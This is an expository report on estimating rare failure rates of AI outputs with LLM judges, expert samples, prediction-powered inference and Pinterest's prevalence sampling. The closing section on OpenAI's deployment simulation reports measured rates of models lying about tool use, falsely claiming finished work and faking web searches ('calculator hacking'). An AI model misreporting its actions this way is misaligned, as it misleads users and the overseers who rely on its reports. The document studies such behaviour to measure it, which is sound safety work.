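### The difference estimator

Suppose an LLM judge gives each of N outputs a score f between 0 and 1, and experts label a random part of them, with y = 1 for unsafe and y = 0 for safe. Let w be one divided by an output's chance of review. The difference estimator is

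θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f + (1/N) Σ w·(y − f),

where the first sum runs over all outputs and the second over the reviewed ones. The first term is the judge's average score, which may be badly wrong. The second estimates the average error in that score and removes it. If the judge's average over 10,000 outputs is 3.0%, and the labels on 500 randomly chosen outputs average 0.8 percentage points less than the judge's scores for them, the estimate is 2.2%.

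The correction is a Horvitz-Thompson estimate, so the result is unbiased no matter how bad the judge is, provided the scores do not depend on which outputs the experts review. A good judge improves precision because the estimate's sampling error comes from the variation in y − f, which is then smaller than the variation in y.

Angelopoulos and colleagues published this idea in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI). Kawano, Li and Parker explain in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) that, for an average over a fixed set of outputs, PPI is the same formula as the difference estimator from survey statistics. They credit Fogliato and colleagues (2024) with noticing this first. Fogliato and colleagues were estimating benchmark scores from a stratified random sample of questions and a classifier's predictions of which answers would be correct.

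A tuned version, PPI++, replaces f with λ·f in both sums. A slope λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a slope of 0 ignores the judge. When the items to label are chosen at random, the best slope comes from regressing the labels on the scores, and PPI++ is then equivalent to the generalised regression estimator from survey statistics.

Tuning matters a lot when failures are rare. In the safety example, suppose the score is just the flag (1 for flagged outputs, 0 for the others) and experts label 2,000 outputs at random. Nine out of ten flagged outputs are safe, so y − f varies far more than y does. Ordinary PPI would have a standard error of about 0.30 percentage points, nearly three times the 0.105 points obtained by ignoring the flag. The tuned slope is about 0.1, because about 10% of flagged outputs are unsafe, and it reduces the standard error to 0.100 points.

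If the developer has already used a flag to stratify the reviews, using it again in the difference estimator adds nothing, as with imputation in the previous section. Only scores that vary within a stratum can improve the two-phase estimate.

### A benchmark and rated conversations

Kawano and colleagues tested these estimators on 9,324 benchmark questions that Microsoft's model phi-4 had answered. They estimated phi-4's accuracy on each of 34 task types from a 10% sample, about 27 questions per type. They repeated the sampling 100 times with each of three predictors of phi-4's success: whether a small model specialised in mathematics had answered the question correctly, whether a small general model had, and the share of earlier models that had. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points.

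| Method | Maths model's answers | General model's answers | Earlier models' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled labels only | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| PPI | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Tuned version | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Tuned and smoothed | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Tuned and smoothed by benchmark | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

Ordinary PPI made the estimates worse with either small model's answers. When a prediction and a label have equal variance, PPI helps only if their correlation is above 0.5, and these correlations were 0.31 and 0.33. Tuning cut the slope to about a third and stopped PPI from making the estimates worse, but they were only slightly better than estimates made without predictions. The earlier models' success rate correlated at 0.61 with phi-4's results and needed almost no tuning.

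Smoothing, an old technique for surveys with few respondents per district, brought larger gains. It pulls each task type's estimate towards a value predicted from the other task types. If d is the sampling variance of an estimate and σ² is the variance of the true values around their predictions, the estimate has weight σ²/(σ² + d) and the prediction has the remaining weight. An estimate from few labels has a large d, so smoothing moves it most of the way to the prediction. With the best predictor and an adjustment for which of five benchmarks a task belonged to, smoothing cut the mean squared error to about half that of estimates from the sampled labels alone. Coverage stayed between 93% and 95% for every method.

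For the second test, Kawano and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated 68,371 responses from 1 to 100. They treated it as the traffic of a single service and used 10% of the ratings to estimate average satisfaction for each of the 63 combinations of model and conversation type. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano predicted every rating for about six dollars. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with the real ratings and lowered the RMSE only from 2.51 to 2.42 points. Adding each response's length, whether it answered the opening prompt, and whether the participant had preferred it to the alternatives lowered the RMSE to 2.15, and smoothing then lowered it to 1.53. Much of this gain probably came from the record of preferences, which most chat services don't have, since participants gave the responses they chose an average of 82 points and the others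 54.

A developer has to choose among these methods without knowing the true rate. The usual approach is cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside some of the labels, computes each method's estimate from the rest, and compares it with the average of the set-aside labels. But that average is very inaccurate when it covers only a few labels. On PRISM, ordinary cross-validation chose good methods but overstated the chosen method's error fourfold. Kawano and colleagues derived a corrected score that chose about equally well and overstated the error by only 7%.

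### Labels from a biased sample

All these results depend on random selection with known probabilities. Kawano and colleagues also used PRISM to test what happens when selection is not random. They selected responses that participants had rejected at about twice the rate of those participants had chosen, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The estimated average rating was too low, and the bias persisted as the sample grew, while the coverage of the 95% intervals fell far below 95%.

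A correlation of only about 0.03 between being in the sample and the rating was enough to cause this. The published ratings and selection rates imply a bias of roughly 4 points. A 10% sample has a typical error of 2.5 points for each combination of model and conversation type, so an interval centred 4 points too low would contain the truth about two thirds of the time. With a 20% sample, the typical error is 1.7 points and coverage would drop below one half, because more labels narrow the interval without reducing the bias.

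PPI does not solve the problem, because the judge's errors in a biased sample differ from its errors elsewhere. GPT-5 nano's scores differed by only 5 points between chosen and rejected responses, while the participants' ratings differed by 28, so correcting with its scores would remove less than a fifth of the bias. An AI developer whose reviewers mainly see conversations that users have complained about has the same problem, and usually doesn't know how strong the selection is.

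### How many reviews a judge can replace

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* calculates how far a judge can reduce the number of human reviews. Let n* be the number needed without a judge, N the number of outputs the judge scores, and ρ the correlation between human labels and the best prediction of them from the judge's scores. With randomly chosen reviews, the same precision requires

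n = n*·(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²·n*/N).

As N grows, n falls towards a floor of n*·(1 − ρ²). If n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, scoring 2,000 outputs reduces the number of human reviews to 65, and further scoring cannot reduce it below 60. If ρ² is 0.1, the floor is 180.

Rare failures tend to make ρ² small. For a yes-or-no judge and a rare failure, ρ² is approximately the judge's sensitivity multiplied by its precision, which gives the 0.09 quoted earlier for the safety example. The tuned difference estimator would therefore need about 10,000 random reviews to match the two-phase design, compared with 11,000 without it. For ρ² to reach 0.8, sensitivity and precision would both have to be about 90%. At a failure rate of 0.22%, the judge could then wrongly flag only about 1 in 4,500 safe outputs.

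*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* also considers reviewing different fractions of two strata, but the savings look small. When ρ² is 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other, uneven fractions reduce the number of human reviews by at most 12.9%. When the values are 0.6 and 0.3, the reduction is barely 2%.

These small savings follow from an assumption that human ratings vary equally in both strata, so that the strata differ only in how well the judge predicts them. What matters for allocation is the standard deviation that remains after prediction. If it is a in one stratum and b in the other, the largest possible saving from uneven fractions, over all sizes of the strata, is

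((b − a)/(b + a))².

With equal variances and ρ² of 0.8 and 0.1, the standard deviations are in the ratio √0.2 to √0.9, about 1 to 2.1, and the formula gives 12.9%. In the safety example, the standard deviations differ by a factor of 21, as explained in the section on computing the estimate, and the limit is 83%. The actual saving is 80% compared with reviewing the same fraction of each stratum. The 12.9% figure therefore applies to ratings that vary by about the same amount in every stratum, such as marks for writing quality, and is little guide to the saving when failures are concentrated in a small flagged group.

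An experiment with real answers falls between these cases. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, GPT-5.5 answered 8,000 multiple-choice questions, 80.54% of them correctly, and stated its confidence each time. The experimenters grouped the answers by confidence, sampled 200 to reveal whether they were correct, and repeated the sampling 5,000 times. The RMSE was 2.41 points with the ideal Neyman allocation and 2.46 when they sampled the same fraction of each group. Simple random sampling would have had an RMSE of about 2.8, so Neyman allocation cut the variance by about a quarter.

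Revealing equal numbers of labels from each group gave an RMSE of 4.56 points, much worse than using no groups. An even split did well in the safety example because the small flagged group contained most of the failures. But here GPT-5.5's answers were concentrated in a few confidence groups, so an even split used most of the labels on nearly empty groups.

The same experimenters also tried using human labels only to measure a judge's error rates, then using the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct the failure rate estimated from its verdicts. Each of eight models judged the answers of the other seven. Even if running the judge cost nothing, only 6 of the 56 pairings needed fewer human labels than simple random review, and none did on a second test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but this method would have needed four times as many human labels as random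 review. A judge that accepted every answer would have been right 80.5% of the time, so 84% is weak evidence that a judge can separate right answers from wrong ones. The tuned difference estimator is safer with such a judge because, in large samples, its slope falls towards zero when the scores are uninformative.

### Giving each output its own chance of review

A developer can give every output its own probability of review, higher where the judge is less certain, instead of forming strata. The multiwave procedure of Kluger and Bates does this with an independent random draw for each output, a method called Poisson sampling. One drawback is that the number of reviews varies. In the safety example, a design that averages 2,000 reviews could easily produce 1,920 one month and 2,080 the next.

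Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, tested a variant called conditional Poisson sampling, which in effect repeats the draws until the sample has exactly the planned size. They ran each design 5,000 times with budgets from 100 to 1,000 labels, on artificial data, opinion polls, income records and predictions of protein structure. The fixed-size version never had a significantly higher RMSE than ordinary Poisson sampling, and was up to 30% better when the predictor was biased. If a predictor's scores are all too high, every extra label lowers the estimate, so the estimate varies with the number of labels. This effect is negligible when a rare failure is estimated from labels alone and every output has the same chance of review. The main advantage of a fixed size is then a predictable workload.

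Both designs usually beat simple random sampling. With a predictor trained on Californian incomes, the fixed-size design estimated average income in four other states with an RMSE 15% lower than that of simple random sampling. But its RMSE was 86% higher in a test where Skalnes and Oberst deliberately distorted a predictor of whether poll respondents approved of Donald Trump. The distorted predictor put approval at 65% when it was 30%. It ranked respondents as well as before, but made confident predictions about many people for whom it was wrong. The design rarely selected those people, and gave them very large weights when it did. Coverage across all the tests was between 86% and 90%, against a target of 90%.

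*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) found the same weakness in a two-phase review of tax records. The review aimed to estimate how many dollars from US foundations went to university research, based on the foundations' short descriptions of each grant's purpose. A rule-based classifier and three language models labelled 121,070 distinct descriptions, and three people read a random sample of 651. A replay of the review then treated those 651 as the whole population, hid their human labels, and revealed some of them under each sampling design.

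In the best design, a first batch of labels trains a model that predicts the probability that each remaining description refers to research. Each description's chance of review in the second phase is proportional to the dollars it represents multiplied by the model's uncertainty. With 100 labels, including the first batch, the RMSE was 42% lower than when the chance depended on dollars alone. The reduction was only 9% to 36% when Koomullil took one reader's labels, or the majority's, as the truth instead of the answers the readers agreed on after discussion. It almost disappeared when the model was constrained so strongly that its predictions hardly varied.

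When an overconfident, uncalibrated model guided the selection instead, the RMSE with 100 labels was $2.39 billion, compared with $1.31 billion for selection by dollars alone. Coverage ranged from 46% to 92% across budgets. An equal mixture of the two designs reduced the RMSE to $1.41 billion. With a well-calibrated model, a mixture was less precise than selection guided by the model alone, but still more precise than selection by dollars alone. These results support the earlier advice to allocate part of the reviews without regard to the judge's confidence.

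Koomullil also tested accepting the machine's label wherever it seemed reliable and having people label only the rest. With a target of at most 10% errors by dollar value, the rule accepted 98% of the dollars, and only 2.6% of those had the wrong label. But the nominal 95% interval for the total contained the truth at most 8% of the time, because the calculation assumed that every accepted label was correct. The corresponding mistake in AI safety is to assume that there are no failures among the outputs that the judge confidently labels safe.

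Simulations with the tax records also confirm that stratification and the difference estimator remove some of the same variance. The labels were generated from the calibrated model's own probabilities. The model's predictions cut the variance by a factor of seven with a simple random sample of descriptions, but by only about 10% when the sample was already stratified by the language models' votes and selected by dollar amount. A developer who has stratified well should therefore not expect PPI to reduce the variance much further.

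### Making the screen optional

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* does not require running the screen on every output. For each output, the procedure can use the AI judge, a person, or the judge first and then a person, and it stops once the evidence is strong enough. It decides between two possible failure rates rather than estimating the rate.

The simulations compared rates of 10% and 20%, with error probabilities of 1%. The judge was right 80% of the time for both kinds of output. Obtaining an output and running the judge on it each cost one unit. The table gives the saving over the cheaper of two simpler plans, one using only people and the other only the judge.

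| Cost of a human label | Saving |
|---|---|
| 2 | None |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 50 | None |

When human labels are cheap, the procedure hardly uses the judge, and when they are very expensive, it relies almost entirely on the judge. It can rely on the judge alone because the simulation assumes that the judge's error rates are known exactly. This judge would flag 26% of outputs at a failure rate of 10% and 32% at a rate of 20%, which are easy to tell apart. At failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, it would flag 20.06% and 20.12%, and an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the assumed false positive rate would hide the difference, so nearly all the evidence about rare failures would have to come from human labels.

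### The missing tests at low failure rates

All of these experiments draw the sample from the same list that defines the true rate. Coverage error is therefore zero by construction, so we cannot conclude from good results that a log or prompt generator represents next month's traffic (see the section on replaying conversations). The PRISM intervals, for instance, describe 68,371 particular responses. They would be too narrow as a forecast for other users, because each participant supplied about 46 of those responses on average.

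The outcomes were also far more common than the failures that matter most in AI safety. GPT-5.5 answered 19% of its questions wrongly, the simulated test compared rates of 10% and 20%, and 28% of the grant descriptions counted as research. In the phi-4 experiment, Kawano and colleagues left out of each repetition any task type whose sampled answers were all correct or all wrong, because its estimated variance was zero. This affected fewer than one task type in 34 on average. With a failure rate of 0.22% and 27 labels per group, about 94% of groups would have no failures among their labels and be left out, as would 79% with 108 labels per group.

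A replay at such a low rate takes a lot of work because someone has to establish the true labels first. In the safety example, experts would need about 8,300 hours to label all 100,000 outputs at five minutes each, and would find only about 220 failures. Researchers can simulate the labels instead, but then they must choose how many failures the screen misses and set the judge's confidence about them, and a developer does not know either of these.

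## Daily measurement on a content platform

Every day, Pinterest estimates how much of what its users see breaks its rules. Dobi and colleagues, who work there, report that the system has run for over a year and covers several content policies. The system uses risk scores to choose a random sample, as in the designs above, but a language model labels the sample and people check only some of the labels.

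The system measures prevalence, which is the share of views that went to violating content on a given day. If item j had C_j views, and Y_j is 1 when the item breaks the policy and 0 when it does not, the prevalence is

θ = Σ C_j·Y_j / Σ C_j, summed over all items that anyone viewed that day.

An image with a million views therefore counts a million times as much as an image with one view. User reports would not give the same information, because many people don't report harmful content, especially if they were looking for it. Pinterest's prevalence estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed reports.

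### From risk scores to a sample

The models that Pinterest uses to enforce its policies give each item a risk score s. On each draw, an item's chance of selection is proportional to the weight

w = C^ν · (s^γ + ε).

The exponents ν and γ control how much an item's views and score affect its chance of selection. Setting ν to 1 and γ to 0 ignores the score, which amounts to picking views at random. Pinterest sets both to 1, so doubling either the views or the score roughly doubles the chance of selection.

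Pinterest gives new items that don't have a score yet the day's median score. The small positive number ε ensures that even items with a score of zero could be selected. Without ε, the estimate would leave out any violations among those items.

However, such an item rarely enters the sample when ε is tiny. When ν and γ are both 1, sampling with this weight is equivalent to making a fraction ε/(s̄ + ε) of the draws by views alone, where s̄ is the average score per view. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, ε is one in a million and s̄ is about 0.2, so only about 1 draw in 200,000 ignores the score. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes a similar system at YouTube with human reviewers and suggests making 10% to 50% of the draws without regard to the score. These draws protect against a new kind of violation that the classifier scores close to zero. With an average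 score of 0.2, reaching that range would require an ε of at least 0.022.

Pinterest uses reservoir sampling to select the sample in one pass through the day's log, without holding tens of millions of items in memory. For each item, the program draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates the key −ln(U)/w, where w is the item's weight. It keeps the first m items, then replaces the one with the largest key whenever a new item has a smaller key. If U is 0.5, an item with a weight of 2 gets a key of 0.35 and one with a weight of 0.01 gets a key of 69, so items with larger weights are more likely to be selected. The program also stores the largest key in the final sample, τ, which is used to calculate an item's chance of being included, about 1 − exp(−wτ).

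To remove the effect of the score, Pinterest uses the Hansen-Hurwitz ratio estimator:

θ̂ = Σ (C·Y/p) / Σ (C/p), summed over the sampled items.

Here p is the item's weight divided by the total weight of all items. When ν and γ are both 1, the views cancel, so each sampled item counts in proportion to 1/(s + ε).

For example, suppose views divide into two groups with the same shares and failure rates as in the safety example, and Pinterest labels 2,000 items.

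| | Score of 0.5 | Score of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of views | 2% | 98% |
| Violations among those views | 10% | 0.02% |
| Expected items in the sample | 1,010 | 990 |
| Weight in the estimate (1/s) | 2 | 100 |
| Expected violations in the sample | 101 | 0.2 |

About 5% of the sampled items are violations. The weighted estimate is (101 × 2 + 0.2 × 100) / (1,010 × 2 + 990 × 100), or 0.22%, which is the true rate. The standard error is 0.049 percentage points, close to the 0.045 that Neyman allocation gives.

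The formula assumes that the same item can be drawn more than once, but a reservoir selects each item at most once. This matters only for very popular items. An image with 0.1% of the total weight would be drawn about ten times in 10,000 draws with replacement but only once in a reservoir, so it would count for a tenth of what it should. Liu suggests splitting such items into several copies before sampling. Pinterest can instead replace p with the inclusion probability calculated from τ.

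### How closely to follow the score

Dobi and colleagues tested different values of γ on an artificial population of 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations. For each value, they drew 500 samples of 10,000 items.

| γ | Width of the 95% interval, compared with γ = 0 | Effective sample size by Kish's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 4,300 |
| 2 | about 0.46 | 800 |
| 4 | about 1.6 | about 100 |

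Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval as much as collecting 3.4 times as many labels would have. At γ = 4, 20% of the sampled items were violations, but a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate. Dobi and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

Kish's formula divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. It measures how uneven the weights are, which is a poor guide to precision when violations are rare. At γ = 1 it gives an effective sample size of 4,300, although the estimate is more precise than one from 10,000 equally weighted items. Dobi and colleagues also put this number into the usual standard error formula to plan how many labels they need. In their own simulation, that would call for about eight times as many labels as necessary. Kish's formula is more useful for detecting extreme weights, such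 as those at γ = 4.

Another test made the scores worse at separating violations from other items. The bias stayed within 0.3% of the true rate, but the interval became up to 63% wider. Kish's formula did not reflect the widening and gave a slightly larger effective sample size, so Pinterest's dashboards also show the number of violations found.

On the real platform, using the score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. These increases alone don't prove that precision improved, since the simulation with γ = 4 found 40 times as many violations as the one with γ = 0 but was less precise. Liu reports that on YouTube, the number of violations in the sample more than tripled and the interval became over 30% narrower, which would otherwise have required about twice as many reviews.

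Liu also derives the best weight, which is proportional to the square root of the probability that an item with that score is a violation. If the score is an accurate probability, γ should therefore be 0.5. Suppose the scores in the example above equalled the true violation rates of 10% and 0.02%. With γ = 1, 91% of the sample would come from the high-scoring group and the standard error would be 0.106 points, no better than ignoring the score. With γ = 0.5, the standard error would be 0.045 points. A larger γ works better in Pinterest's simulation because its scores are not probabilities. An item scoring 0.5 has a 0.5% chance of being a violation, while one scoring 0.8 has a 72% chance. A developer should check how the score relates to actual failures before choosing γ.

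### Labels from a language model

The language model reads the written policy, the image or frames from the video, and the accompanying text. It returns a label, a reason and its confidence. The system labels over a million items a day, at about 5% of the cost of human review. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pinterest previously used the majority vote of three people.

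Before Pinterest launches a new measurement, the model's labels must agree closely enough with such majority votes and with a reference set labelled by policy specialists. After launch, people check a random subset of the daily sample. Pinterest normally calculates the published prevalence from the language model's uncorrected labels, so the human checks serve only to monitor the estimate. In the two-phase design described earlier, the estimate instead comes directly from the experts' labels.

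Changing the instructions can change which content the language model labels as a violation. Tian and colleagues compared several models with a single human reviewer on a reference set for adult content. With one prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 caught 13.5 percentage points more of the violations than the reviewer did, but its false positive rate was 16.5 points higher. With a more cautious prompt, its false positive rate was 0.5 points lower than the reviewer's, but it caught 10.3 points less of the violations. About half of the items in this set are violations, and the set deliberately includes difficult cases, so error rates in ordinary traffic would be different.

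Pinterest applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the system is supposed to detect. At the first threshold, the measured prevalence would be about 11% too high if the model missed no violations. The smallest detectable changes in three policy areas are 5% to 6.5%, so the second condition may be met first.

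Applying the first rule to rare failures would take a lot of human review. With a measured rate of 0.22%, the threshold is a false positive rate of 0.022%. To show that the language model's false positive rate was below this, a developer would need, by the rule of three, about 13,600 outputs that people had confirmed as safe, with none wrongly labelled by the model. That is more than the 11,000 random human reviews that would match the precision of the two-phase design in the worked example. The language model saves human work only if the developer can reuse the validation for many measurements.

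When a week's prevalence shifts unusually, Pinterest relabels the sampled items and sends specialists the violations that most affect the estimate. It treats sudden rises as suspect until checked, since false positives push the estimate up. A developer who copies this should check ordinary weeks the same way, because correcting only the high estimates would make the long-run average too low.

Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures and the language model's error rates for each policy confidential. Outsiders can rerun the simulations, but they can't compare the false positive rate with the prevalence to judge how wrong the published trend might be. The published precision is a clue to how rare the violations are. With 10,000 labels a day, Pinterest can detect a 5% change from one week to the next in one policy area, if the daily errors are independent. In the example with a rate of 0.22%, the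 same number of labels would be enough to detect only a change of about 15%. So probably either violations are more common in that policy area than in the example, or the risk score is much better.

### Measuring moderation accuracy under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that accuracy in the literal sense would give regulators little information. A simple keyword filter they built classified nearly 95% of 1.7 million news-site comments correctly but removed only a third of the toxic ones. They propose reporting a system's precision and its recall (the share of violations it removed).

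A platform can estimate precision by checking a random sample of what it removed. To estimate recall, it also has to estimate how many violations are still visible, which is as hard as estimating how many unsafe outputs a screen has missed. Wei and colleagues sort the visible comments by a classifier's score into eight groups of equal size. In a pilot, people label 50 comments from each group, and the results determine how the remaining labels are divided among the groups.

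Of the comments the keyword filter left visible, 4.1% were toxic. The method needed about 940 labels to estimate this share to within a fifth of its value, while simple random sampling needed 2,247. The best possible groups and allocation would have needed only 353, but finding them requires knowing the labels in advance. On six Reddit forums, the method reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. The estimated recall for personal attacks ranged from 10% on a politics forum to 84% on a legal advice forum. These are upper limits, because Wei and colleagues had to assume that every comment the moderators removed was a personal attack.

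Unlike Pinterest's system, this method uses human labels for the estimate itself and counts each comment once, however many people read it. Groups of equal size also work less well for rarer failures. In the safety example, the top group would contain 12.5% of all outputs, mixing the flagged 2% with many more harmless ones. Even with the best allocation, the variance would be about twice that of separate flagged and unflagged strata.

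The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* has since standardised these reports. Platforms had to start collecting data in the new format on 1 July 2025, and the first reports were due in early 2026. The new reports include precision and recall as well as accuracy, for each service and language.

### From a platform's content to a model's outputs

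A developer could use Pinterest's sampling method on a chat model's live traffic. Each output usually has one reader, so the view count drops out of the weight, leaving s^γ + ε. The service can calculate a key for each output as the model produces it. But each label covers less traffic, because nearly every answer from a chat model is different, whereas Pinterest can label a popular image once and apply the label to thousands of views.

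Pinterest also reuses its labels in a way that may not work for a new model. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates prevalence in about 100 product experiments at a time without labelling more items. Pinterest divides the risk scores into ranges, uses the daily sample to estimate the share of items in each range that are violations, and applies these shares to the mix of scores in each experiment. In a test of stricter filtering, the estimated fall in prevalence was 1.03 percentage points with this method and 0.70 with new labels from the language model. For a second category, the falls were 0.49 and 0.31 points. Sampling error may explain part of these differences.

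The method assumes that a given score corresponds to the same chance of a violation in every experiment. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, for example when the same score corresponds to different chances of a violation for art and for home decoration. A developer who compared two models by their screen scores alone would be making a similar assumption. That assumption would be wrong if the new model's failures were harder for the screen to recognise, so the developer would need fresh expert labels for the new model's outputs.

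The largest difference is in the sampling frame. Pinterest's log lists everything the platform showed that day and how often, so an estimate for that day has almost no coverage error. A developer can get close to this for a released model, but an unreleased model has no traffic to log, so the developer has to replay old conversations.

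## Forecasts from replaying real conversations

In the most direct test of replay so far, OpenAI forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT and compared the forecasts with real traffic after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

OpenAI picks user messages uniformly at random from conversations with the current model and has the new model write the next answer to each. An automatic audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each known kind, a grader (a language model with fixed instructions) labels every answer, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on the new model's real traffic. In the formula for the failure rate, θ = Σ D(x) · p(x), D comes from the old conversations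 and p from the new model.

The replay stops after one answer. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the versions that reason in writing before they answer. The graders covered 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and nine mostly concern dishonest behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

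OpenAI excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, its coding agent Codex, and traffic from its own employees, business customers on the Enterprise plan, outside developers and users who do not allow their data to be used for improving models. The forecasts and the real rates both come from the remaining traffic, so comparing them would not reveal a coverage error even if failures were ten times as common among business customers.

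### Predicting whether a failure will become more common

OpenAI already had a set of prompts from real traffic, called Challenging Prompts, which it chose because they had made earlier models misbehave. If a new model does worse on them than the old one, a developer might expect more failures after release. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts from Challenging Prompts with forecasts from replay for the nine content categories that both cover, over three releases. In 13 cases the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 and Challenging Prompts in 7.

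Challenging Prompts made three of its six errors in the extremism category, where it predicted no change because every model had a perfect score. Without that category, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. The two cases that account for this difference both concern help with violent crime, so the evidence for replay's advantage is weaker than it appears from the overall totals of 12 correct predictions for replay and 7 for Challenging Prompts.

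A developer also does not know beforehand which rates will change a lot. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, while guessing would have been right about 7 times. A small predicted rise or fall is therefore weak evidence with either method.

### Predicting the rate itself

The table shows seven of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged answers per 100,000.

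| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its use of tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, and it implied a large fall, whereas the real rate tripled. The content forecasts also tended to be too low. They totaled 222 flags per 100,000 answers across the eleven categories, compared with 312 in real traffic.

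OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, with the largest errors roughly ten times larger. Over 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Both figures overstate the method's accuracy, because some kinds of failure are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 would also have given a median error of about a factor of 1.5, and a correlation of 0.87, against 0.88 for replay.

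Williams and colleagues compared the two approaches formally with a score called the negative log-likelihood. If the forecast is p, and the graders flag K of N real answers, the score is

−(K·ln p + (N − K)·ln(1 − p)) / N.

A lower score means that the real count was less surprising given the forecast. Replay scored better than assuming unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. A test of whether replay was better gave a p-value of 0.66, which is no evidence that it was.

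This average depends mostly on the common categories. Forecasting half the true rate worsens the score by about 0.19 times that rate, so the same mistake counts 87 times as much for fabricated facts as for self-harm. If fabricated facts were excluded, replay would have had the better average. A developer who worries mainly about rare and severe failures would need to weight the categories differently, and should choose the weights before seeing the results.

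Williams and colleagues point out that replay had a smaller error than the assumption of unchanged rates in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. But selecting categories this way favors replay, because the assumption of unchanged rates is wrong by at least that factor in all 11.

### Corrections to the registered forecasts

The team filed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 and its scoring method in a public registry on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, to prevent hindsight from influencing the test. It then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

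The team found two mistakes, both of which had favoured replay. A bug in the code had worsened the predictions from Challenging Prompts. Someone had copied the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of unchanged rates look worse.

| Forecasts | Replay against unchanged rates | Replay against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
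| 20 April, before seeing the real rates | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Corrected, after seeing the real rates | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. For the nine categories that Challenging Prompts cover, there are 512 ways to assign a plus or minus to the nine differences in score. In the corrected analysis, 24 of them give an average at least as favourable to replay as the observed average, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.047.

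This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmatory. A confirmatory test follows a plan that researchers fix before seeing the data, and they corrected this one afterwards. The corrections were honest and went against their own method, but the only forecasts that existed before the release gave a p-value of 0.13.

### Errors from the replay and errors from new prompts

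A forecast can be wrong because the new model behaves differently in the replay than in real use, which changes p(x), or because users send different prompts after the release, which changes D(x). To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The gap between that replay and GPT-5.4's real rates comes from the replay environment. The gap between that replay and GPT-5.4's replay on GPT-5.2's conversations comes from the change in prompts. The total error is the product of these two errors, so they can partly cancel.

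The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was that they ran the model through different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed.

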